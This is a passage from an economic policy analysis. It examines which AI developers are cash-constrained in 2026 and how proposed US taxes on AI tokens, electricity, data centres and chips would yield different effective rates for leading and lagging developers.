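Forecasts of the shortage can't fill this gap. Matsuoka projects that the cost of training a frontier model will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal, and to $38 billion if the shortage lasts. A developer with a fixed budget could afford less than half as much training in the second case as in the first. But both projections assume that the compute used in frontier training grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, whatever it costs. In effect, they assume that frontier developers' demand for compute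 has an elasticity of zero, and a study of the shortage would have to measure that elasticity.

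## Which AI developers are short of cash in 2026

AI developers in late 2026 don't divide as neatly as those in the opening example, where the leader could always raise money and the laggard couldn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable public models, but several less advanced developers belong to some of the richest companies in the world, and OpenAI has cut its latest fundraising by at least a third.

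The table sorts developers by how capable their best models are and by who would pay if they needed more compute.

| | Backed by a large established business | Backed mainly by investors |
|---|---|---|
| At the front | Google | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Behind | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba | SpaceX's AI division, Mistral, Moonshot |

The rows could soon change. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures during 2026 and then regained momentum. Some developers also don't fit neatly into either column. SpaceX has a rocket and satellite business as well as investors, and DeepSeek, which is missing from the table, built its early models with money from a Chinese hedge fund. The columns don't show whether a developer is cash-constrained, which depends on both who backs it and how much compute it wants.

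### Losing money and lacking money

Suppose a small developer makes a profit of $20 million a year and wants a $500 million cluster of chips that would more than pay for itself. If nobody will lend it the money, it is cash-constrained despite its profit. A developer that loses $10 billion a quarter isn't constrained if investors will cover the loss and pay for all the compute it wants.

OpenAI is closer to the second case. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays figures from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, the adjusted figure leaves out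 $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and an operating loss should not be treated as the amount of cash spent.

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash flow for the same period at plus $3.9 billion. Most of the loss was an accounting charge, including $72.4 billion for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The notes became more valuable because the company did, and Anthropic records that increase as a loss.

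Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other capital investments. It's a better guide than net loss to whether a developer is short of cash, but a negative figure doesn't show that a company is constrained, because a company can spend more than it brings in only if it has savings or can raise money. A developer with neither has to keep its free cash flow at zero or above. Alphabet, Google's parent, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which is better evidence that it has access to money than that it lacks it. Still, Alphabet would have to pay a new tax from reserves, by borrowing or by cutting something else.

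### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports the company's explanation. It had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term terms, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and had booked $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme that used no cash. (Comparing its revenue with OpenAI's exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.)

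Anthropic was not short of cash. On 30 September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). On 19 November, it first sold shares to the public, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may have received less than that, because existing shareholders were also selling shares and the company receives nothing from their sales, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

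However, Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is six times the money it had available in September. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion, about a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

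So Anthropic is not short of cash now, but it could be if its revenue stopped growing. It would then have a lot of compute and little cash, which is a different problem from the laggard's in the earlier examples.

### How close OpenAI is to its limit

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn, it planned to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After AI shares fell, it reduced the round to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. It had received about $11 billion of this by 6 November. OpenAI has also postponed its IPO until 2027.

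The lower valuation alone doesn't do much to explain why OpenAI's round was smaller. Raising $30 billion would have meant selling 2.4 percent of the company at the new valuation instead of 2.1 percent at the old one, a small difference if the money would have bought valuable compute. It's therefore plausible that investors were unwilling to provide the full amount, but OpenAI may not have needed all of it yet.

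OpenAI's adjusted operating losses in the second and third quarters came to $21 billion. If the full $122 billion arrived in cash in March, and if OpenAI's cash spending matched its losses, about $101 billion of that would have remained at the end of September, enough to last a little over two years at the third-quarter rate of loss. Either assumption could be badly wrong, since investors often pay for large rounds in instalments and a company building data centres can spend far more cash than it reports as a loss.

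On this estimate, OpenAI can pay its current bills and could get a modest amount of extra compute. A shortage of cash may still limit its plans. A developer that expects to run out of money in two years, and isn't sure investors will fund it again, has reason to value each dollar it holds today at more than face value.

### What the fall in AI shares changed

The Nasdaq index dropped 2.9 percent on 30 October, after the big technology companies had published their latest results, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The technology companies' spending helped to cause the fall, as did poor guidance from the chipmaker Intel.

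Anthropic and OpenAI then tried to raise money in the same weak market, with very different results. The market may have reduced the amount Anthropic raised, since people familiar with its plans had talked in October of raising $100 billion or more. But Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, so investors would evidently have paid more. OpenAI was seeking at most a quarter of what Anthropic's IPO raised.

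A fall in share prices can constrain one leading developer and not another, even when their models are about equally good. Developers that need to sell shares soon, such as OpenAI, are the most exposed. Anthropic has already raised its money, so it can wait longer for prices to recover.

Selling shares can also cost a company more than a tax would. The shares sold in Anthropic's IPO ended their first day of trading worth almost $14 billion more than buyers had paid, a loss to Anthropic and the other sellers. Some discount is normal in an IPO, but in Myers and Majluf's model, this kind of loss makes firms reluctant to issue stock.

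Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that heavier borrowing by the technology giants could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. If so, smaller AI developers might find it harder to raise money.

### Laggards with more money than the leaders

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are the clearest examples of AI developers that trail the leaders but are not short of cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez compiled the capital spending plans below, which include Alphabet's for comparison.

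| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, and its operations brought in almost $183 billion in cash. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to prevent it from developing a better model.

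Capital spending is a poor measure of how much compute a company devotes to its own AI. It includes Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, as well as chips that companies rent to other developers. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone was about $121.3 billion in November, and Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) puts its October commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. Some of Google's capital spending therefore pays for Anthropic's compute, and adding the two companies' figures together would count it twice. Capital spending also leaves out electricity and some of the compute that companies rent from others.

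The long-term commitments are larger but even harder to interpret. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), which summarises a count by Bloomberg. Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's total is for data-centre leases that have not yet started, with payments spread over up to 30 years. The $3 trillion also includes spending unrelated to data centres, such as on Meta's consumer hardware and the content that Google and Amazon license.

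These companies do use outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Oracle, which rents out compute, doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028 and is relying partly on supplier financing and customers' advance payments to reduce its upfront costs. It seems closer to a cash shortage than Alphabet or Microsoft. This matters to developers because a compute provider that is short of cash may build fewer data centres.

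SpaceX is the hardest of the five to classify. It raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, which is less than it may spend on capital projects this year. Anthropic's contract to rent SpaceX's chips runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*. The rent, $15 billion a year, would cover about a sixth of SpaceX's planned capital spending, so the leading developer is helping to finance a rival that is behind it. If a tax led Anthropic to end the contract, SpaceX would lose the rent but could use the chips to train its own models.

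### Smaller and Chinese developers

Mistral, a French start-up, better fits the original description of a laggard. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised €1.7 billion, then worth about $2 billion. That was too little to buy even one of the $3 billion to $5 billion chip clusters described earlier, and a 10 percent tax would add $300 million to $500 million to the price. But Mistral could rent a cluster instead, and the 2025 figure doesn't indicate how much it could raise now.

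Falling prices for AI services may threaten a small developer more than its compute bill does. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively to win customers. Nolan reported that Anthropic said its own price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but a small rival that matched the discounts without investors to cover the loss would have less to spend on compute.

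Alibaba is one of the rich laggards, because it has large shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025, it pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Amazon expects to spend on all its capital projects in 2026. Moonshot is a start-up funded by investors, so it is more likely to be short of cash, but this is a guess based on its ownership, not its accounts.

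Chinese developers may be short of chips rather than money, since US export controls limit what they can buy. If so, a tax might not reduce their compute at all, as in the earlier example of a leader held back by a chip shortage. Treating every Chinese laggard as cash-constrained would then give the wrong prediction about which developer loses more compute.

### What a 10 percent charge would cost

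Suppose a government taxed each developer's compute spending at 10 percent, and spending didn't change in response. To estimate the tax bills, we need to know how much each developer spends on compute, and none of the figures above measures exactly that.

For Anthropic, the $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months is a reasonable starting point for estimating annual compute spending. OpenAI's compute spending has to be estimated from its total costs. Its revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of $20.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $84 billion a year. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, about half of its operating expenses. If compute makes up between half and three quarters of OpenAI's costs, it spends $42 billion to $63 billion a year on compute. For Alphabet and Microsoft, the table uses all capital spending, so it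 probably overstates their compute spending.

| Developer | Spending taxed | Annual bill | Money to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $70 billion | $7.0 billion | 5 percent of the money available on 30 September |
| OpenAI | $42–63 billion (estimate) | $4.2–6.3 billion | 38 to 57 percent of the $11 billion received by 6 November |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Up to $20.5 billion | 26 percent of the $80 billion it planned to raise |
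| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $17 billion | 9 percent of a year's cash from operations |

OpenAI's tax bill would be 3 to 5 percent of the $122 billion it raised in March. It looks heavy in the table mainly because the table compares it with a small recent round. On the rough estimate of OpenAI's remaining cash, the tax would make the money run out about three months sooner. The autumn's fall in share prices, which coincided with a cut of at least $10 billion in its fundraising, probably affected its finances more than a year of the tax would.

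Anthropic's tax bill would be small relative to its cash but large relative to its profit. Its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, a profit of about $2.5 billion. The tax would take $1.75 billion a quarter, more than two thirds of that profit. Anthropic could pay this, but it might decide some of its compute was no longer worth buying. If it also kept renting $5 billion of short-term compute each quarter on top of its $70 billion of commitments, its annual bill would rise from $7 billion to $9 billion.

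The comparison for Microsoft also makes the tax look easier to pay than it is, because it uses cash from operations before capital spending. Subtracting the $170 billion of planned capital spending would leave about $13 billion, which is less than the tax, though this is only a rough check because the two figures cover different 12-month periods. Microsoft could easily borrow the difference, but a small developer with cash, spending and tax in the same proportions might not be able to.

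### Who would give up compute

How much compute a developer cuts depends on its price elasticity of demand, not on the size of its bill. A developer on a fixed budget always cuts compute by 9 percent when the price rises 10 percent. An unconstrained developer would cut it by 17 percent if its elasticity were 2 and by 3 percent if its elasticity were 0.3.

Suppose OpenAI had a fixed budget and Anthropic did not. If Anthropic's demand for compute had an elasticity of 0.3, its compute would rise by about 7 percent relative to OpenAI's. With an elasticity of 2, it would fall by 9 percent relative to OpenAI's. Either way, the tax would change the balance between two leading developers. Meta and Microsoft are not short of money and might react as Anthropic would, in which case the tax would not change their compute relative to Anthropic's.

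Anthropic recently rented $5 billion of compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts, which suggests that its short-run elasticity of demand for compute is low. This is weak evidence, because its demand was growing so fast that it might have bought even more at a lower price. Its contracts are stronger evidence. Dina reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) that Anthropic had $518 billion of compute contracts that it largely could not cancel. If a tax began next year, Anthropic could quickly give up its short-term rentals and contracts with exit clauses, but it would have to keep paying for most of the rest.

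Long contracts would also force a constrained developer to make deeper cuts to its uncommitted compute. Suppose it has $50 billion to spend, half of it already promised under contracts that let the supplier pass on the tax. A 10 percent tax raises the cost of the contracted compute from $25 billion to $27.5 billion. The remaining $22.5 billion, which must also cover the tax, buys 18 percent less uncommitted compute, while the developer's total compute falls by 9 percent. If it runs safety tests on compute rented by the week, those tests would be among the first things it could cut.

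## How one tax rate becomes several effective rates

A developer's effective tax rate is the tax it bears as a share of its compute costs, after exemptions, deductions and changes in the prices it pays. Two developers can face the same legal rate but have very different effective rates, depending on what the law counts as compute, who must pay and when. Recent American proposals to tax AI differ on all three points.

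### The bill to tax AI tokens

The token tax that Osmonbekov reported on is part of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August. It would apply to firms that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, each firm would owe the larger of two amounts:

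- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with related companies

Both rates would go up if unemployment rose above 5 percent on the bill's chosen measure, U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs. The tax would exclude some research and nonprofit uses and would begin one year after the bill became law.

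Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that companies might otherwise avoid the tax by redefining a token. Revenue would usually determine the bill. A developer that sells $10 billion of tokens at market prices owes $200 million by the token measure and $300 million by the revenue measure. The token measure gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the developer's revenue, which could happen if the developer gives many away and the law counts those tokens.

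As a share of compute costs, the tax would be heavier for developers that already sell a lot. Anthropic spends about half its revenue on compute, so a tax of 3 percent of revenue would be about 6 percent of its compute costs. A laggard that spends twice its revenue on compute, mostly for training, would pay an effective rate of 1.5 percent.

The bill has a different rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company that deploys such a model pays the tax, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A laggard could therefore avoid some tax by publishing its model, but it would lose customers who pay for access.

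### Taxes on data, electricity and chips

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the largest technology companies on AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed taxing data centres' electricity, and Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data-centre operators (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) describes the exemptions in Wyden's August white paper.

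| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's token tax | Token value or AI revenue | 2 or 3 percent, rising with unemployment | Some research and nonprofit uses |
| Kelly's AI usage tax | Data that AI generates | A price per 10 kilobytes | Smaller technology companies |
| Salinas's electricity tax | Electricity that data centres use | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres of 1 megawatt or less |
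| Wyden's data-centre tax | Operators' gross receipts | Low single digits, in percent | Corporate IT departments, small data centres and most built before 2024 |

The 10-kilobyte unit in Kelly's bill comes from a Bloomberg Tax column that Leahey (2026) quotes. Ten kilobytes is roughly 1,700 words of plain English, while a five-megabyte video clip would count as 500 units. Two answers of the same length would owe the same tax even if one took a hundred times as much compute. The effective rate on compute would therefore be lower for a developer whose models use a lot of compute to produce a short answer, unless the law also counted their intermediate reasoning.

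The electricity tax is closer to a tax on compute, but a small one. If an AI chip and its share of the cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the tax is 1.5 cents an hour, or 1.5 percent for a developer whose compute costs $1.00 an hour. A developer with older chips that need twice the electricity would pay 3 cents for the same work. The exemption would hardly help a frontier developer that has fallen behind, because about 670 of the 1.5-kilowatt chips would use a full megawatt. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year from all data centres, about a quarter of what a 10 percent compute tax would cost Anthropic alone.

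Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wants an electricity tax on top of Wyden's tax. It suggests that the government could adjust the rate for operators that cut local households' energy prices by at least 1 percent. Operators that could afford these cuts might then pay less tax per kilowatt-hour than those that couldn't.

Virginia already imposes a surtax on data centres' electricity while exempting their equipment from sales tax. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026), the exemption costs the state about three times the maximum the surtax can raise. An operator that replaces its chips often could therefore save more from the exemption than it pays in surtax.

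Importers would pay a chip tariff only on hardware. If chips make up half the cost of compute, a 25 percent tariff raises that cost by 12.5 percent. Suppose the government waives the tariff for any company that promises to invest $10 billion in domestic data centres, which the leader can do and the laggard can't. Although the tariff would still have a single legal rate, a laggard with a fixed budget would lose 11 percent of its compute while the leader would lose none, so a five-to-one lead would grow to 5.6 to one.

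### Owning and renting

Suppose a developer that owns its data centres spends $1.00 on an hour of compute, while one that rents pays $1.60. A 10 percent tax on value costs the owner 10 cents and the renter 16 cents, so both have an effective rate of 10 percent. If the tax applies only to sales, the owner pays nothing because it doesn't sell the compute. A flat tax of 10 cents an hour is 10 percent of the owner's cost but only 6.25 percent of the renter's price.

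| Tax | Owner's cost per hour | Renter's cost per hour | Renter's cost compared with owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.60 | 1.60 times |
| 10 percent of value | $1.10 | $1.76 | 1.60 times |
| 10 percent of value, sales only | $1.00 | $1.76 | 1.76 times |
| 10 cents an hour | $1.10 | $1.70 | 1.55 times |

A tax on sales alone would favour developers that own their compute, whether or not they lead. Google would gain an advantage over Anthropic, which rents its compute, although both are leading developers. Meta, which trails both, would also gain an advantage over Anthropic.

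Virginia avoids this problem for electricity by applying its surtax to the power data centres generate as well as the power they buy. In Casar's bill, counting transactions with related companies would make it harder for a developer to avoid tax by selling AI cheaply to its own subsidiary.

Wyden's tax on gross receipts might miss the compute a developer uses to run models in its own data centre, because the developer may have no receipts for it. To address this, the white paper proposes a minimum tax on large data-centre users, which Wyden presents as a measure against tax avoidance. Lautz and colleagues warn that the minimum tax could cover anyone with a complex financial arrangement with a data centre. It would depend on thresholds for a developer's assets and expenses, so a laggard that rents compute might fall below them.

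A tax on gross receipts can also apply more than once to the same compute. Suppose a data-centre company charges a cloud supplier $1.00 an hour, and the supplier charges a developer $1.60. If both owe 4 percent of their receipts and pass on the whole cost, the developer's price rises by about 7 percent. If one company did both jobs, the price would rise by about 4 percent.

### How much a cloud supplier passes on

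A renter's effective rate also depends on how the supplier changes its price. According to a 2026 white paper from the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, a tax borne mainly by new data centres would fall most heavily on the largest cloud companies. These companies could recover some of the tax from the developers that rent their chips.

Suppose the supplier pays $1.00 for an hour of compute, charges $1.60 and must pay a flat tax of 10 cents an hour. The table gives four standard cases.

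| Market for rented compute | Price after the tax | Renter's effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| The supply of chips is fixed | $1.60 | 0 percent |
| One supplier, whose sales fall by the same amount for each extra cent it charges | $1.65 | 3.1 percent |
| Many competing suppliers, whose costs per hour don't depend on how much they sell | $1.70 | 6.25 percent |
| One supplier, whose customers have a constant elasticity of demand | $1.76 | 10 percent |

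If the supply is fixed, charging more would leave some chips unrented, so the supplier absorbs the tax. If suppliers compete, the extra 60 cents covers their other costs, such as staff and idle chips, so they must raise their price by the full 10 cents to stay in business. In the last case, the supplier's most profitable price is always 1.6 times its cost, so it raises its price by more than the tax.

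In these cases the supplier treats all customers alike, but large customers negotiate their own contracts. If the supplier absorbs half of a 10-cent tax for the leader and none for the laggard, the leader pays 5 cents more and the laggard pays 10 cents more. If both had been paying the same price, the laggard's effective rate would be about twice the leader's.

The effective rate also depends on the supplier's profit margin. With a 4 percent tax on gross receipts, a supplier with $100 of receipts and $90 of expenses owes $4, or 40 percent of its profit. If its expenses are $98, the same $4 is 200 percent of its profit. Lautz and colleagues use these two rates to show how heavy a tax in the low single digits can be. The supplier with $98 of expenses must raise its price or close. A laggard that rents from small, low-margin suppliers may therefore face a larger price increase than a leader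 that rents from a highly profitable one.

Developers could in turn charge their customers more. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, a critic of AI excise taxes expects consumers to end up paying them. But developers would still owe tax on training before a new model had any customers.

### Deducting the tax from profits

If a company can deduct a compute tax from its taxable profit, the deduction lowers its profits tax. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that pays $1 billion in compute tax owes $210 million less in profits tax, so its net cost is $790 million. A loss-making developer owes no profits tax to reduce, so it bears the full $1 billion for now.

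The loss-making developer may be able to use the deduction later. If it becomes profitable in five years, the $210 million it then saves is worth about $150 million today at a discount rate of 7 percent. For a cash-constrained developer that could earn 40 percent a year on extra money, the same saving is worth only about $39 million today.

Deducting the compute tax lowers a profitable developer's cash bill but does not change how much compute is worth buying, because profits tax also reduces what the developer keeps from the income that each extra unit brings in. Suppose a unit costs $1.00, the compute tax is 10 cents, both are immediately deductible and profits are taxed at 21 percent. The developer keeps 79 percent of the income and bears 79 percent of the $1.10, so it buys the unit if the income is at least $1.10. A loss-making developer needs the same income to break even.

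The profitable developer would be more reluctant to buy compute if it couldn't deduct the tax. It would still keep only 79 percent of the income, but it would bear the whole 10 cents, so the unit would have to bring in almost $1.13.

| | Cost of a $1 billion tax bill now | Income needed from a $1.00 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable, tax deductible | $790 million | $1.10 |
| Profitable, tax not deductible | $1 billion | $1.13 |
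| Loss-making, either rule | $1 billion | $1.10 |

One draft bill takes the second approach. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites an Axios report that Senator Brian Schatz was planning a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. Because the tax is progressive, companies with more revenue would presumably pay a higher rate.

Even for profitable companies, the deduction may be worth less than 21 cents on the dollar. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. A company whose other deductions already bring its taxable profit close to zero may have to save an extra one for later, as a loss-making developer would.

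### Paying at purchase or during use

Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years. A 10 percent tax on new chips takes $4,000 on the day of purchase. A tax on use could instead take $1,000 at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 7 percent, those four payments are worth about $3,390 today, so a developer with plenty of money would save about 15 percent by paying over time. The same payments are worth only about $1,850 to a cash-constrained developer that can earn 40 percent a year on extra money, a saving of more than half.

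Renting has a similar effect. The cloud supplier pays the tax on a new chip upfront and recovers it through the rent, so the laggard pays gradually under either tax.

A tax on new chips, unlike a tax on use, also exempts the chips a developer already has. If the government announces the tax a year ahead, a developer with enough money can buy more chips before it takes effect. A year's interest at 7 percent on a $40,000 chip is $2,800, less than the $4,000 of tax avoided. Buying early pays off only if the chip is useful in the meantime or doesn't lose much value. A laggard that has already spent its budget can't buy early.

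A tax on new chips does not raise the cost of running them, but a tax on use adds to the cost of every hour, including hours spent on safety tests. A developer on a fixed budget might then cut its testing, unless the law exempted safety tests from the tax.

Two of the proposals would instead end bonus depreciation (the immediate deduction for equipment) for data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which Lautz and colleagues analyse, would do this for data centres used at least 20 percent for AI. Wyden's plan would also remove the research tax credit, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

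Losing immediate deduction adds $168 million to the first-year tax bill of a profitable developer that buys $1 billion of chips, if the normal schedule lets it deduct 20 percent that year. The developer recovers the money through later deductions, so the lasting cost is only about $23 million at a 7 percent discount rate. Lautz and colleagues' estimates for Warner's bill show the same pattern, with the bill raising $6.9 billion in 2027 but reducing revenue by $1.1 billion a year by 2036.

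Warner's bill would initially cost a leader such as OpenAI less than a profitable laggard such as Microsoft, because OpenAI is making a loss and has no profits tax to save.

Warner's bill also has an exception for buildings with one of the top two ratings for environmental design. A developer building its own data centre could choose to meet that standard, but one that rents must take whatever buildings are available.

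### The debate over large and small developers

Ramzanali supports using taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power, and lists many ways to tax AI. The *Economic Forces* essay and Korinek and Lockwood are more critical of taxing compute. The essay quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They object that taxing something businesses use to produce other things makes the whole economy less productive. This would be true even if every developer had equal access to money, so it doesn't show which developer would lose more compute.

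Taxing large companies does not necessarily reduce concentration. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* claims only that if taxation can address concentration in the digital industry, it will probably encourage innovation and a more equal society. A uniform rate takes the same percentage from every developer. A government would need rising rates or an exemption for small developers to tax the largest ones at a higher percentage.

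Critics who worry about small firms mostly mean firms that use AI or build on other companies' models, as in the warnings from ITIF and from Faivre and Cen mentioned earlier. ITIF does not discuss developers' unequal access to finance. Lautz and colleagues argue that all businesses should be able to deduct their investment costs on the same terms, but they don't compare developers that can borrow with those that can't. At least one smaller company supports a tax. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on AI tokens.

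The critics also disagree about how strongly builders of data centres respond to cost. Lautz and colleagues expect slower deductions to discourage some investment. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to end subsidies for data centres but predicts that companies will build them anyway. His prediction isn't a measurement of elasticity, but if it is right, large developers' demand for compute may be inelastic, the condition under which a uniform tax widens a leader's advantage over a laggard on a fixed budget.

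Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI and raising revenue conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves less to tax. In the earlier example of a 25 percent tax, the leader paid the most when it kept all its compute, which was also when its lead grew most.

A fixed tax per token also becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper, unless the government updates it. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. After one year at that pace, a tax that started at 1 percent of the price would equal 200 percent. A laggard that sells its tokens for less than the leader does would have a higher effective rate throughout.

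According to the newsletter, American customers could also avoid a tax on domestic providers by using foreign ones. Lautz and colleagues make a similar point about data centres built abroad, which neither Warner's nor Wyden's plan would cover. A foreign laggard could therefore pay an effective rate of zero, and an American developer could do the same on any compute it moved overseas. A rich developer can probably move compute more easily than a poor one.

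Effective rates could also differ because of how the government measures compute. *Token Taxes*, a paper on using such taxes to reduce the economic risks of AGI, proposes collecting usage data through the large cloud providers, which already record how much compute their customers use. This would work well for developers that rent, but a developer with its own data centres would have to report its own use and could more easily understate it. The paper discusses fairness mainly between countries, since those with little compute would miss out on the revenue, rather than between rival developers.

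Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax paid in stock instead of cash. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would give the government half of their stock. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that the tax would cover data centres and computing infrastructure as well as AI services. A developer with $190 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $210 million would owe half its stock, so a lagging developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing.

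Above the threshold, the stock tax would not necessarily reduce a developer's budget for compute. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and wants to raise $2 billion. New investors would get about 9 percent of the company, whether or not the government already owned half of the rest. The existing shareholders would bear the loss, as their stake would fall from 91 percent to 45 percent. The developer could still raise the $2 billion as long as new investors believed that the government wouldn't take half of their shares later.
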